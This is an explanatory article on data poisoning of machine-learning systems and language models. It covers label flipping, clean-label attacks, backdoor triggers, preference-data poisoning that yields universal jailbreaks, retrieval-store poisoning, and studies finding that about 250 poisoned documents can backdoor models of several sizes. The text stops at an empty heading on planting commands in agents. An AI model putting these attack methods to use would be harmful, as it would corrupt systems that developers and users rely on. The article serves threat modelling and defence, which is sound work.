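# Data poisoning of AI systems and the open problems in defending against it

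## What data poisoning is and where it acts in training

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. An attacker changes some of the training examples or adds new ones, the developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished system misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. A mail filter might start to block a competitor's offers, or a language model might give bad advice whenever a certain company's name comes up. The attacker needs only some influence over what ends up in the training set and does not have to break into the developer's computers. Large training sets mostly come from sources that a great many people can influence.

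Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that makes an already trained, unaltered model fail. For example, a spammer might evade a filter by misspelling a telltale word to get one message through. If the spammer instead gets the filter to learn something false, that is poisoning, and the damage lasts until someone repairs or retrains the filter.

### Who can touch the training data

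An image classifier is the simplest case. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts photographs of road signs. She collects photographs, pays people to label each one ("stop", "speed limit"), and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match the labels. Anyone who supplies or labels the photographs can poison this system. If she downloads a model that somebody else trained and adapts it, or hires an outside firm to do the whole job, she has to trust those people too. The outside firm has the most control, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, because it runs the entire training process and only has to return a model that passes the customer's accuracy check.

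Researchers differ on what counts as "poisoning". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use "data poisoning" for attacks that alter only the training data, and "model poisoning" for attacks that also tamper with the training procedure. The distinction matters for judging evidence because an attacker who can only supply data has no control over how the developer trains on it.

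Training a language model involves more stages than training a sign classifier, and different people have access at each. It begins with a web crawl, in which automated programs fetch billions of pages. Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or upload code may contribute to the training data, usually without knowing it. The developer then filters out duplicates, junk and pages that score badly on some measure of quality. These filters are meant mainly to improve the text, so fluent, sensible-looking poison has a fair chance of passing them. Anyone who can influence the filtering rules can also affect which text is removed. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all the literature concerns text that attackers insert or replace, and that poisoning by deletion remains understudied.

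Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, adjusts the model's parameters to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in the filtered text from the tokens before it. An attacker doesn't need access at this stage because the poisoned text is already in the training data.

The stages that follow are together called post-training. The developer first fine-tunes the model on requests paired with good responses written by contractors, volunteers or other models. Many such collections are public, and Fendley and colleagues count over 100,000 datasets on the repository Hugging Face alone. Fine-tuning collections are far smaller than a web crawl, so each example can influence the model more. In one experiment that Fendley and colleagues review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model, and the bias spread to topics the answers didn't cover.

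In preference training, which comes next, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. A dishonest annotator can mark the worse answer as better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of the data here is the model's own output, so the parts an attacker can tamper with are the task descriptions, the scoring, and any documents the model reads while it works.

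A model's parameters stop changing once it is deployed, so a hostile user can only attempt evasion, which means crafting inputs that the model handles wrongly. But if the developer saves conversations for the next round of training, users can also poison the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Cinà and colleagues list among the real cases of poisoning, was designed to learn from the people who talked to it, and it learned offensive statements from them.

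### The two attacks as formulas

Write θ for all the parameters of a model, x for an input and y for the right answer to it. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer to x gets worse. An evasion attack is then a search over one input:

> Find the δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the attacker can use, for instance because people would notice a bigger change. The parameters θ in the formula stay fixed. An attacker with access to the model can try a δ and see the result immediately.

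Poisoning has two levels, because a training run sits between what the attacker does and what he gets:

> Choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to maximize A(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the θ that minimizes the sum of L(θ, x, y) over all examples (x, y) in D ∪ P.

D is the clean training set. P is the set of examples the attacker contributes, |P| is their number, and k is the most he can insert. θ(P) denotes the parameters the developer gets by training on the combined set, D ∪ P. A is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the model's loss on ordinary inputs, if he wants to ruin the model, or the probability of one particular wrong answer. The lower line is ordinary training, done honestly, and the attacker can influence A only through it.

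Cinà and colleagues describe a slightly different version of the problem, in which the attacker already controls certain examples but can alter them only within limits. Solving either version exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must retrain the model after every change to P to see its effect. Attackers can reduce the computation by practising on a substitute model of their own or by approximating the effect of training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes an approximate method called MetaPoison that worked against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial training service. Many attacks skip the search and add a fixed pattern to some examples, which the model then learns during training. This takes much less computation, but Cinà and colleagues warn that it may work less well and be easier to detect.

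### A spam filter and seven invoices

The lower level can be small enough to do by hand. SpamBayes, a free mail filter, scores each word by counting, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out its formula in 2008. Let S be the number of spam messages in the training set and s the number of those that contain the word; let H and h be the same counts for legitimate mail. Then

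> score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam and 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail. The real program then smooths these scores and combines them over a whole message. The toy version here skips both steps and blocks a message if its one informative word scores above 0.5.

A spam filter is trained on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 8 of the legitimate ones, so its spam score is 200 / (200 + 800) = 0.20, and the filter delivers invoices. An attacker then gets some ordinary invoices labeled "spam" into the training set.

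| Mislabelled invoices added | Spam in training set (S) | Spam with "invoice" (s) | Score | Next invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 | delivered |
| 3 | 103 | 5 | 0.38 | delivered |
| 6 | 106 | 8 | 0.49 | delivered |
| 7 | 107 | 9 | 0.51 | blocked |

The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, is seven. The poison rate, their share of the training data, is 7 in 207, or 3.4%. If the developer had ten times as much mail but "invoice" still occurred in just 2 spam messages and 8 legitimate ones, seven poisoned messages would still be enough, at a rate of only 0.35%. If the messages containing "invoice" also increased tenfold, the attacker would need 66. He has to outweigh the clean messages that contain the word, and the amount of other mail hardly affects how many poisoned messages that takes.

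Poisoned training data can be correctly labelled. The attack messages that Nelson and colleagues used were real spam, labelled as spam, but full of words from legitimate mail.

### How researchers measure attacks and filters

We can test the toy filter on a fresh batch of 200 messages with the same make-up, assuming it correctly judges every message without the word "invoice". Before the attack, it delivers all 8 legitimate invoices and 2 spam ones. After the attack, it blocks all ten.

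The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, rises from 0% to 8%. Recall, the share of spam that the filter catches, also rises, from 98% to 100%, so a developer who watched recall alone would conclude that the filter had improved. Precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, falls from 100% to about 93%. The same measures apply when a developer screens training data for poison, where a false positive is a clean example thrown away and recall is the share of the poison caught.

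The attacker instead measures the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the behaviour he wanted appears. In the toy case, it appears for 8 out of 8 legitimate invoices, or 100%. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of cases outside the attack that the model still gets right, and in the toy case it has not changed.

The designer of a backdoor wants high values of both. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, and the trigger is the word, pattern or situation that satisfies that condition. "Invoice" is a crude trigger because plenty of legitimate mail contains it. A more careful attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so a test on ordinary inputs will not reveal the behaviour.

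Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable because success can be scored differently. Fendley and colleagues define the rate as the average of a score F over n triggered inputs, where F ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how fully each output shows the intended behaviour. F can count only one specific wrong answer as a success, or any wrong answer. Under the looser rule, the model's ordinary mistakes also count as successes. In a 2017 road-sign experiment, a network trained without poisoned data correctly classified 82.0% of signs carrying the attacker's sticker, so even this network would have an 18% attack success rate under the looser rule.

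### From mail filters to web-scale models

The history of data poisoning starts with spam, more than a decade before that experiment. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, a developer of mail filters, showed how to find words that would get a spam message past one user's filter, which is evasion. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked the training data instead. They added a hundred common English words to the body of every spam message in a public test collection. The filter's precision fell from 84.7% to 67.1% while its recall rose slightly, which implies that it blocked roughly 235 of the collection's 2,412 legitimate messages instead of 87. But the experiment poisoned every spam message, and Stern and colleagues thought a real attack would need all the most active spammers to cooperate.

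In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published attacks and tried one of his own, flooding a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute what it had learned. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. The 2008 attack on SpamBayes made that conclusion hard to defend. Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The message count somewhat understates the attacker's effort, because the messages were very long. With 204 attack messages, the attack text contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

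Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, directly tackled the two-level problem for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest margin they can find. They took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label, and shifted its pixels a little at a time in whichever direction raised the error of the retrained classifier. In the runs they show, adding one such image to 100 clean ones raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

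Wrecking a large neural network this way turned out to be much harder, and as late as 2022 Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether anyone could do it in practice. Backdoor attacks are less demanding, because the attacker wants to plant only one reaction and prefers that the model still perform well on everything else. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the source of the road-sign figures above, added stickered copies of stop signs, labelled as speed limits, to a classifier's training set. With one of the three stickers tested, the network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%.

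Average accuracy can hide a drop in one class, however. With another sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker trains the network, and in some of their experiments on handwritten digits they had to change the training settings to make the attack work. Their results show that a network with a backdoor can pass an accuracy check, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker who can only supply data could achieve.

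That kind of attacker became the main concern with language models, because their training text comes largely from strangers. Fendley and colleagues found 65 papers on poisoning such models, whether through the data or through the training procedure. Only 23 of them addressed whether the planted behaviour survives further fine-tuning, although behaviour planted in pretraining has to survive every later training stage to reach users.

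## Describing an attack by its goal, its means and the stage it targets

A spammer who pads messages with ordinary words and an attacker who puts stickers on stop signs can both poison training data, but a defence that stops one may be useless against the other. Before choosing defences, a developer therefore writes a threat model, a short description of who might attack the system, what they can tamper with, what they want and how much effort they can spend. For poisoning, the developer mainly has to answer three questions: what the attacker wants the trained model to do wrong, what a person checking the poisoned examples would see, and at which stage the examples enter training.

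### What the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts poisoning attacks mainly by the damage they do. An availability attack, such as the one on SpamBayes, makes the model worse at everything, until people stop relying on it. A targeted attack changes the model's answer to one or a few inputs that the attacker picked before training, for instance to get a particular malicious program past a virus scanner. A backdoor attack changes the answer to every input that carries the trigger.

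Availability attacks are usually the easiest to notice because they lower ordinary measures such as precision and recall, though the developer may find out only after paying for the training run. A targeted attack barely changes those measures. If a test set of 10,000 photographs includes the one the attacker chose, accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, and most test sets won't include it.

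The goal also determines whether the attacker has more to do after training. In a targeted attack he can wait, because the chosen input needs no alteration. In a backdoor attack he normally also has to get the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. However, Fendley and colleagues describe attacks with an "identity trigger", in which the attacker relies on something the inputs already contain, such as a politician's name. Ordinary users then set off the behaviour without knowing it. If outsiders can't tamper with a deployed system's inputs, they can't add a trigger such as a sticker, but an identity trigger can still work.

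Some attacks don't fit neatly into one type. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker makes the model fail only on a chosen group of inputs, such as loan applications from one district. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker needs to know very little about the model, but needs more poisoned examples for larger groups. They also cite an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues, which suggests that no defence will work against such attacks in general.

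Another attack that is hard to classify targets detectors that monitor industrial plants for tampering. Operators retrain such a detector on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the readings of a corrupted sensor while this data is being collected can train the detector to accept them, so that it misses the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack. But the detector might still work well on everything else, and then the usual advice for availability attacks, to monitor overall performance, would not help much.

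Language models give attackers more possible goals, because a wrong answer can be an insult, a slanted summary or a refusal. Vassilev and colleagues add a category for these models called misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around the developer's restrictions on what the model will produce. Such goals are hard to test for unless someone defines a way to measure them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, whose work Fendley and colleagues review, trained models to slant their summaries and translations towards a chosen opinion, and measured the strength of the slant with a scoring function. A developer likewise needs to describe the attacker's goal in her threat model as something she can count, such as "the assistant insults customers who mention a competitor" rather than "the attacker wants to damage our reputation".

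### What the poisoned examples look like

In label flipping, the attacker gives a genuine input a false label, as with the invoices marked "spam". The attacker needs some control over the labels but no knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that ruining a whole model this way may require mislabeling a large share of the training data. A targeted attack is much easier. The attacker inserts several copies of the target, or examples close to it, with the desired label, and the model learns to give the target that label.

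An attacker can also change the input and the label together. *BadNets* used photographs of stop signs that had a sticker on them and were labelled "speed limit", and anyone who looked at one could see that something was wrong. A comparable example for a language model would pair a question containing an unusual added phrase with an absurd answer. Fendley and colleagues call an example "dirty label" if a human checker would reject its label, whether or not the attacker also altered the input.

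Clean-label examples would pass that check. They matter most where the attacker can submit data but someone else labels it, and Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as an example. Anyone can upload a program file to a service that collects suspicious files, and antivirus signatures or another outside method then determines its label.

A correctly labelled picture can teach a model something false. One way to do this is feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues used in *Poison Frogs* in 2018. An image classifier first reduces a picture to a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer chooses a label from those features alone. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same features. The attacker starts with a picture from the class he wants the model to assign to a target picture, and searches for small changes that hardly affect how it looks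 but move its features close to the target's.

Suppose a network reduces every photograph of a road sign to a single number, with speed-limit signs near 2 and stop signs near 8, and gives each new photograph the label of the training example with the closest number. The attacker's target is a photograph of a stop sign that the network places at 7, where the closest training example is another stop sign at 7.5. The attacker contributes a photograph that anyone would call a speed-limit sign, altered so that the network places it at 6.9. An annotator correctly labels it "speed limit". It is now the closest example to the target, so the network labels the target a speed-limit sign, but it still labels a stop sign at 8 correctly.

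Real networks use far more numbers, and they draw a boundary between the classes instead of looking up the closest example. The effect is similar, because a boundary that puts the poisoned picture on the speed-limit side will probably put the target there too. The attack works best when the developer downloads a network and retrains only its last layer, because the features then don't change. If she trains the whole network, the features do change, and those of the two pictures can move apart. Shafahi and colleagues attacked that case as well. Two later methods, ConvexPolytope and BullseyePolytope, fit the poison to several networks at once to make it more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

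*Witches' Brew*, a 2021 paper by Geiping and colleagues, describes an attack that influences the training steps instead. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient and uses it to adjust every parameter to reduce the loss on the current examples. The attacker would like the model to train on his target with a false label, but a checker would spot that example. So he uses gradient matching, making small changes to correctly labelled pictures until, together, they change the parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled target would. For example, suppose the mislabelled target would change a model's two parameters by +3 and −4. Two altered pictures would have the same combined effect if one changed the parameters by +2 and −1 and the other by +1 and −3.

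Vassilev and colleagues call *Witches' Brew* state of the art among targeted attacks. They add that researchers have tested this family of attacks only on images, except for StingRay, which requires control of a large fraction of the training set. Feature collision and gradient matching both rely on tiny changes to an input, such as making a pixel slightly darker. Text does not allow such small changes, and Fendley and colleagues point out that adding "no" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Attackers who want clean-label text therefore swap in synonyms or rewrite whole sentences. Only 15 of the 65 papers in the review by Fendley and colleagues deal with clean-label attacks.

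Fendley and colleagues also found that researchers rarely ask people to judge the examples, and instead keep the changes small and assume that a person would still give the same label. Fendley and colleagues propose counting the examples on which a human would disagree with the attacker's label, although their formula as printed counts agreements. A developer who reads that an attack is "clean-label" should check whether anyone showed the examples to a person, because human review might catch more of them than the term implies.

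Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose labels the attacker can change. The attacker also needs a network to compute features or gradients, so a threat model should record what he knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when he knows the design but not the parameters. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the developer's training procedure, which lets him test the attack before carrying it out. Someone posting on a public forum usually can't do that with much confidence.

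### Where the poison enters

To poison pretraining data, an attacker has to publish text or code where a crawler will find it, and he can't tell whether the developer's filters will keep it. Researchers have planted backdoors this way in language models they trained from scratch. Code is a separate case because an insecure function can compile, pass its tests and do what its comments describe, so checking that code works does not remove the poison. Vassilev and colleagues list code assistants that suggest insecure code as a possible result, and Fendley and colleagues cite 2024 work on this by Aghakhani and colleagues. A programmer who accepts such a suggestion passes the vulnerability on to everyone who uses her software.

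In models that handle both pictures and text, an attacker can also target the visual encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack from 2025, BadVision. When a picture contains the trigger, the poisoned encoder produces the numbers for a different picture that the attacker chose, and the system answers as if it had seen that one. The attacker does not have to change the language model, so a developer who builds on somebody else's encoder could check all her own text data and still end up with a poisoned system.

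To poison instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and responses, an attacker needs to get examples into one of the collections that developers use. In 2023 Wan and colleagues tied the names James Bond and Joe Biden to positive sentiment. They tried both dirty-label examples and clean-label ones, in which every text labelled positive really was positive. A reviewer has no reason to object to "I like Joe Biden" with the label "positive", because the label is correct. But if the name keeps appearing in positive texts, the model can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of approval, and then misjudge a hostile text that mentions it. The examples mislead because of how the attacker selected them, which a reviewer can't see by reading them one at a time.

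Vassilev and colleagues write that the damage extends beyond sentiment, and that a model poisoned during instruction tuning can give wrong summaries or degenerate output whenever a request contains the trigger phrase. Wan and colleagues also found that larger models seemed more susceptible than smaller ones. If that holds generally, developers can't rely on a model's size to protect it from a few bad examples.

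Later attacks at this stage are subtler. Xu and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the instructions and left the responses unchanged, so a reviewer who reads only the responses would find nothing wrong. Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to respond to requests on a chosen topic as though they included a hidden instruction, for example to describe a politician negatively. Li and colleagues review a 2025 attack on models that read pictures and text, in which the trigger is a mismatch between the two, such as a caption that gives an object the wrong colour. A filter that inspects the picture and caption separately would miss this trigger, because neither is suspicious on its own.

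Poisoning preference data requires a different kind of access, because the attacker has to influence how people judge answers. The developer usually uses these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 how a dishonest annotator could exploit this process. When a request contains the trigger, the annotator marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce such answers in response to the trigger.

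Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a universal jailbreak, a word or phrase that gets the model to drop its restrictions whatever the request. Such a backdoor is more useful to an attacker than a single wrong answer, because anyone who learns the trigger can use it for purposes the annotator never thought of. The attack depends on more steps than poisoning during instruction tuning, because the reward model has to learn the false preference and the assistant then has to encounter it often enough during reinforcement learning to pick it up. But developers often collect preferences from many people, which makes it easier for a dishonest one to join.

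The evidence for all these stages comes from experiments in which the same researchers poisoned the data and trained the model. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list happened after release, to systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Microsoft took down the chatbot Tay after less than a day of conversation with users. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and classifiers began to misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Continuous updating gives the attacker some of that control, so a developer who retrains on user data every week should probably start her threat model with those updates.

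### Where the taxonomies disagree

Developers often start from a published taxonomy instead of writing their own. Besides the NIST one, many use the list of top risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The 2025 edition covers poisoning in the entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. The three sources agree that altered pretraining or fine-tuning data counts as data poisoning, but they disagree about many related cases.

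| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP, 2025 | Fendley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters training data | data poisoning | data poisoning | data poisoning |
| Attacker alters the training procedure or the parameters | model poisoning | same entry as data poisoning | model poisoning |
| Bad data that nobody planted | not an attack | among the listed risks | not an attack |
| Attacker alters documents that a deployed model looks up | indirect prompt injection | partly here, partly in a separate entry | outside the review |

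OWASP defines data poisoning the most broadly. Its entry mentions malware hidden in model files, which runs when someone loads the model, and users who unknowingly reveal private information that later appears in the model's answers. Both are real risks, but a defence against poisoned examples doesn't stop malware, and users who accidentally reveal their own information aren't attacking anyone. OWASP also treats data poisoning as an attack on integrity, meaning that it makes the model give wrong answers, while Vassilev and colleagues count some poisoning as an attack on availability. Their division is more useful to a developer planning tests, because a drop in overall accuracy and one planted answer call for different tests.

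The largest disagreement is over how to classify attacks on retrieval stores. Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a document in that collection can change the answers without changing the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a deployed model through material it reads. Fendley and colleagues leave it out because they include only attacks that interfere with training.

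OWASP's position is less clear. Its definition of data poisoning includes "embedding data", and embedding means converting text into lists of numbers, which is also how many retrieval stores index their documents. But OWASP has a separate entry for retrieval systems, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, and the Japanese translation of that entry lists injecting harmful content as one way to exploit these weaknesses. The 2026 edition, which OWASP published on August 4 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), also lists the two separately. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth.

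The distinction between poisoning a retrieval store and poisoning training data matters in practice. Deleting a poisoned document from a retrieval store ends the attack, but behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned examples remains after the developer deletes them, until the developer retrains or repairs the model. The numbers of poisoned documents needed for the two attacks also aren't comparable. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom, in which a single poisoned document in the store was enough to steer a model's answers. That result can't be used to estimate how many documents an attacker would need in a training set, where the model also learns from all the other data.

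Even so, a developer who adopts the narrow definition can't ignore the store, because the same person can often write to both the store and the training data. OWASP recommends keeping information from users in a searchable database so that developers can correct it without retraining. But an attacker's text can then also affect answers without retraining, as soon as the system retrieves it. If the developer later fine-tunes on the contents of the store, a planted document becomes poisoned training data even under the narrow definition.

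### A threat model for a support assistant

A hypothetical company that sells washing machines downloads an open language model to answer its customers' questions and fine-tunes it on 12,000 questions with answers. Its staff wrote 9,000 of the answers. The company took the other 3,000 from a public customer forum, using every answer that the person asking had marked as helpful. One possible attacker owns a repair business.

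| Part of the threat model | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The owner of an independent repair firm who wants more customers |
| Access | Several forum accounts; he can ask a question, answer it and mark the answer helpful. No access to staff answers, training code or the model |
| Knowledge | He knows from the forum's terms of use that the company trains on posts, but not which model it uses |
| Goal | When a customer asks about a worn drum bearing, the assistant recommends his firm |
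| Means | Clean-label: correct repair advice that also mentions his firm |
| Stage | Fine-tuning |
| Budget | 60 accepted answers over six months |
| Observation that would reveal success | For any one fault, more than 1% of test answers name a business that is not on the company's approved list |

In the NIST taxonomy this is closest to a subpopulation attack, since the assistant gives wrong answers to one group of questions. Fendley and colleagues would say it has an identity trigger. Customers with worn bearings will ask about them anyway, so the attacker needs no access to the finished assistant.

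The last row was the hardest to work out because the company doesn't know in advance which firm or which fault an attacker will choose, so it can't search for his name. Instead, it has to count how often the assistant recommends each outside business, separately for each fault. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test questions concern drum bearings, and the assistant names the attacker's firm in 70 of those answers and no outside firm anywhere else. The rate is 0.7% over the whole test, which is below the threshold and easy to put down to chance, but 70% among the questions about bearings. Even a rate that high wouldn't prove an attack, because honest customers also recommend repair shops they like. But the company would learn from it that the assistant is doing what this attacker wants, and which forum posts to read first.

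The table covers one attacker and one route. If the assistant also searches the forum while answering, the same attacker could get his result with far fewer posts, and the company should write a separate threat model for that. It would need another for a dishonest employee, who could write answers that nobody outside the company ever sees.

The budget is the least certain entry. Sixty answers are 0.5% of the training data, but if 140 honest examples also deal with drum bearings, they are 30% of the examples about that fault. The attack on the toy mail filter needed enough false invoices to outweigh the honest ones. A language model doesn't tally examples that way, so the company can't tell from either percentage whether sixty answers would be enough.

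## Estimating how much poisoned data an attack needs

The washing-machine company can express its attacker's budget as 60 answers or as 0.5% of the training data. The two figures are equivalent for this dataset but imply different things about larger ones. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a developer who collects ten times as much clean data forces the attacker to write ten times as much poison. If it needs a fixed number of examples, the extra clean data doesn't protect the developer, who has probably let in more text from strangers to get it.

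Early research on pretraining measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. After fine-tuning and preference training the models on clean data, they tested for four planted behaviours. Three survived: the models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, repeated their input when the trigger appeared, including any confidential instructions, and favoured certain products and false facts in comparisons without any trigger. The fourth, complying with harmful requests when the trigger was present, did not measurably survive.

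Zhang and colleagues also tried their strongest attack, the gibberish one, with smaller shares of poisoned data, and it still worked at 0.001%. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so that share was always a million tokens. We can't tell from this experiment whether a model trained on ten times as much data would have needed ten million poisoned tokens.

### Seventy-two models and 250 documents

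Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because an earlier study found that it makes good use of a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each version with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

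They planted the same gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues used. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

The team measured nonsense by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict from the ones before them. For a text of T tokens, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a language model gave to each token before seeing it,

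> perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T )

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and at 1 in 500 it is 500. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised every model's perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

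The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

> 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
>
> 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
>
> 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens are 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model. If poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model had also required 0.0035% of its training tokens, the attacker would have had to write about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

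"Near-constant" is an imprecise estimate, because the team tried only three counts of poisoned documents. If the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240, the final results would look the same. The measurements during training are better evidence that the number needed changes little with model size. At the same fraction of training, the models had seen equally many poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor appeared at about the same fraction in all of them, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

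One likely reason the clean text made so little difference is that it hardly ever contained the trigger. As in the toy mail filter, the poison has to outweigh only the clean examples that contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues offer another reason, that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

### The same test during fine-tuning

To check whether the result held beyond gibberish, the team planted a backdoor that made a half-trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered texts that switched language, depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on the poison rate. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples used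 for a single parameter update. They suspect that it takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the model to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80% of the time.

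For those GPT-3.5 experiments they fitted a formula to the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

> success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

At a success rate of 80%, the formula implies that k grows by only about 17% when n grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000. But it predicts k itself poorly. With the constants as printed, it gives about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula.

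The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an attacker who only posts on a forum doesn't know what it is.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

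Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, and they could not explain why. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

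They also tried a simple imitation of safety training, in which they taught the models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero for Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test was unusually favourable to the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour the team had planted, which a developer doesn't normally know.

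None of the 72 models went through realistic post-training, so the result with 250 documents applies to raw pretrained models, which few customers use. Zhang and colleagues showed that a gibberish backdoor can survive fine-tuning and preference training, but the smallest amount of poisoned data that clearly worked was a million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

### Planting a command in an agent

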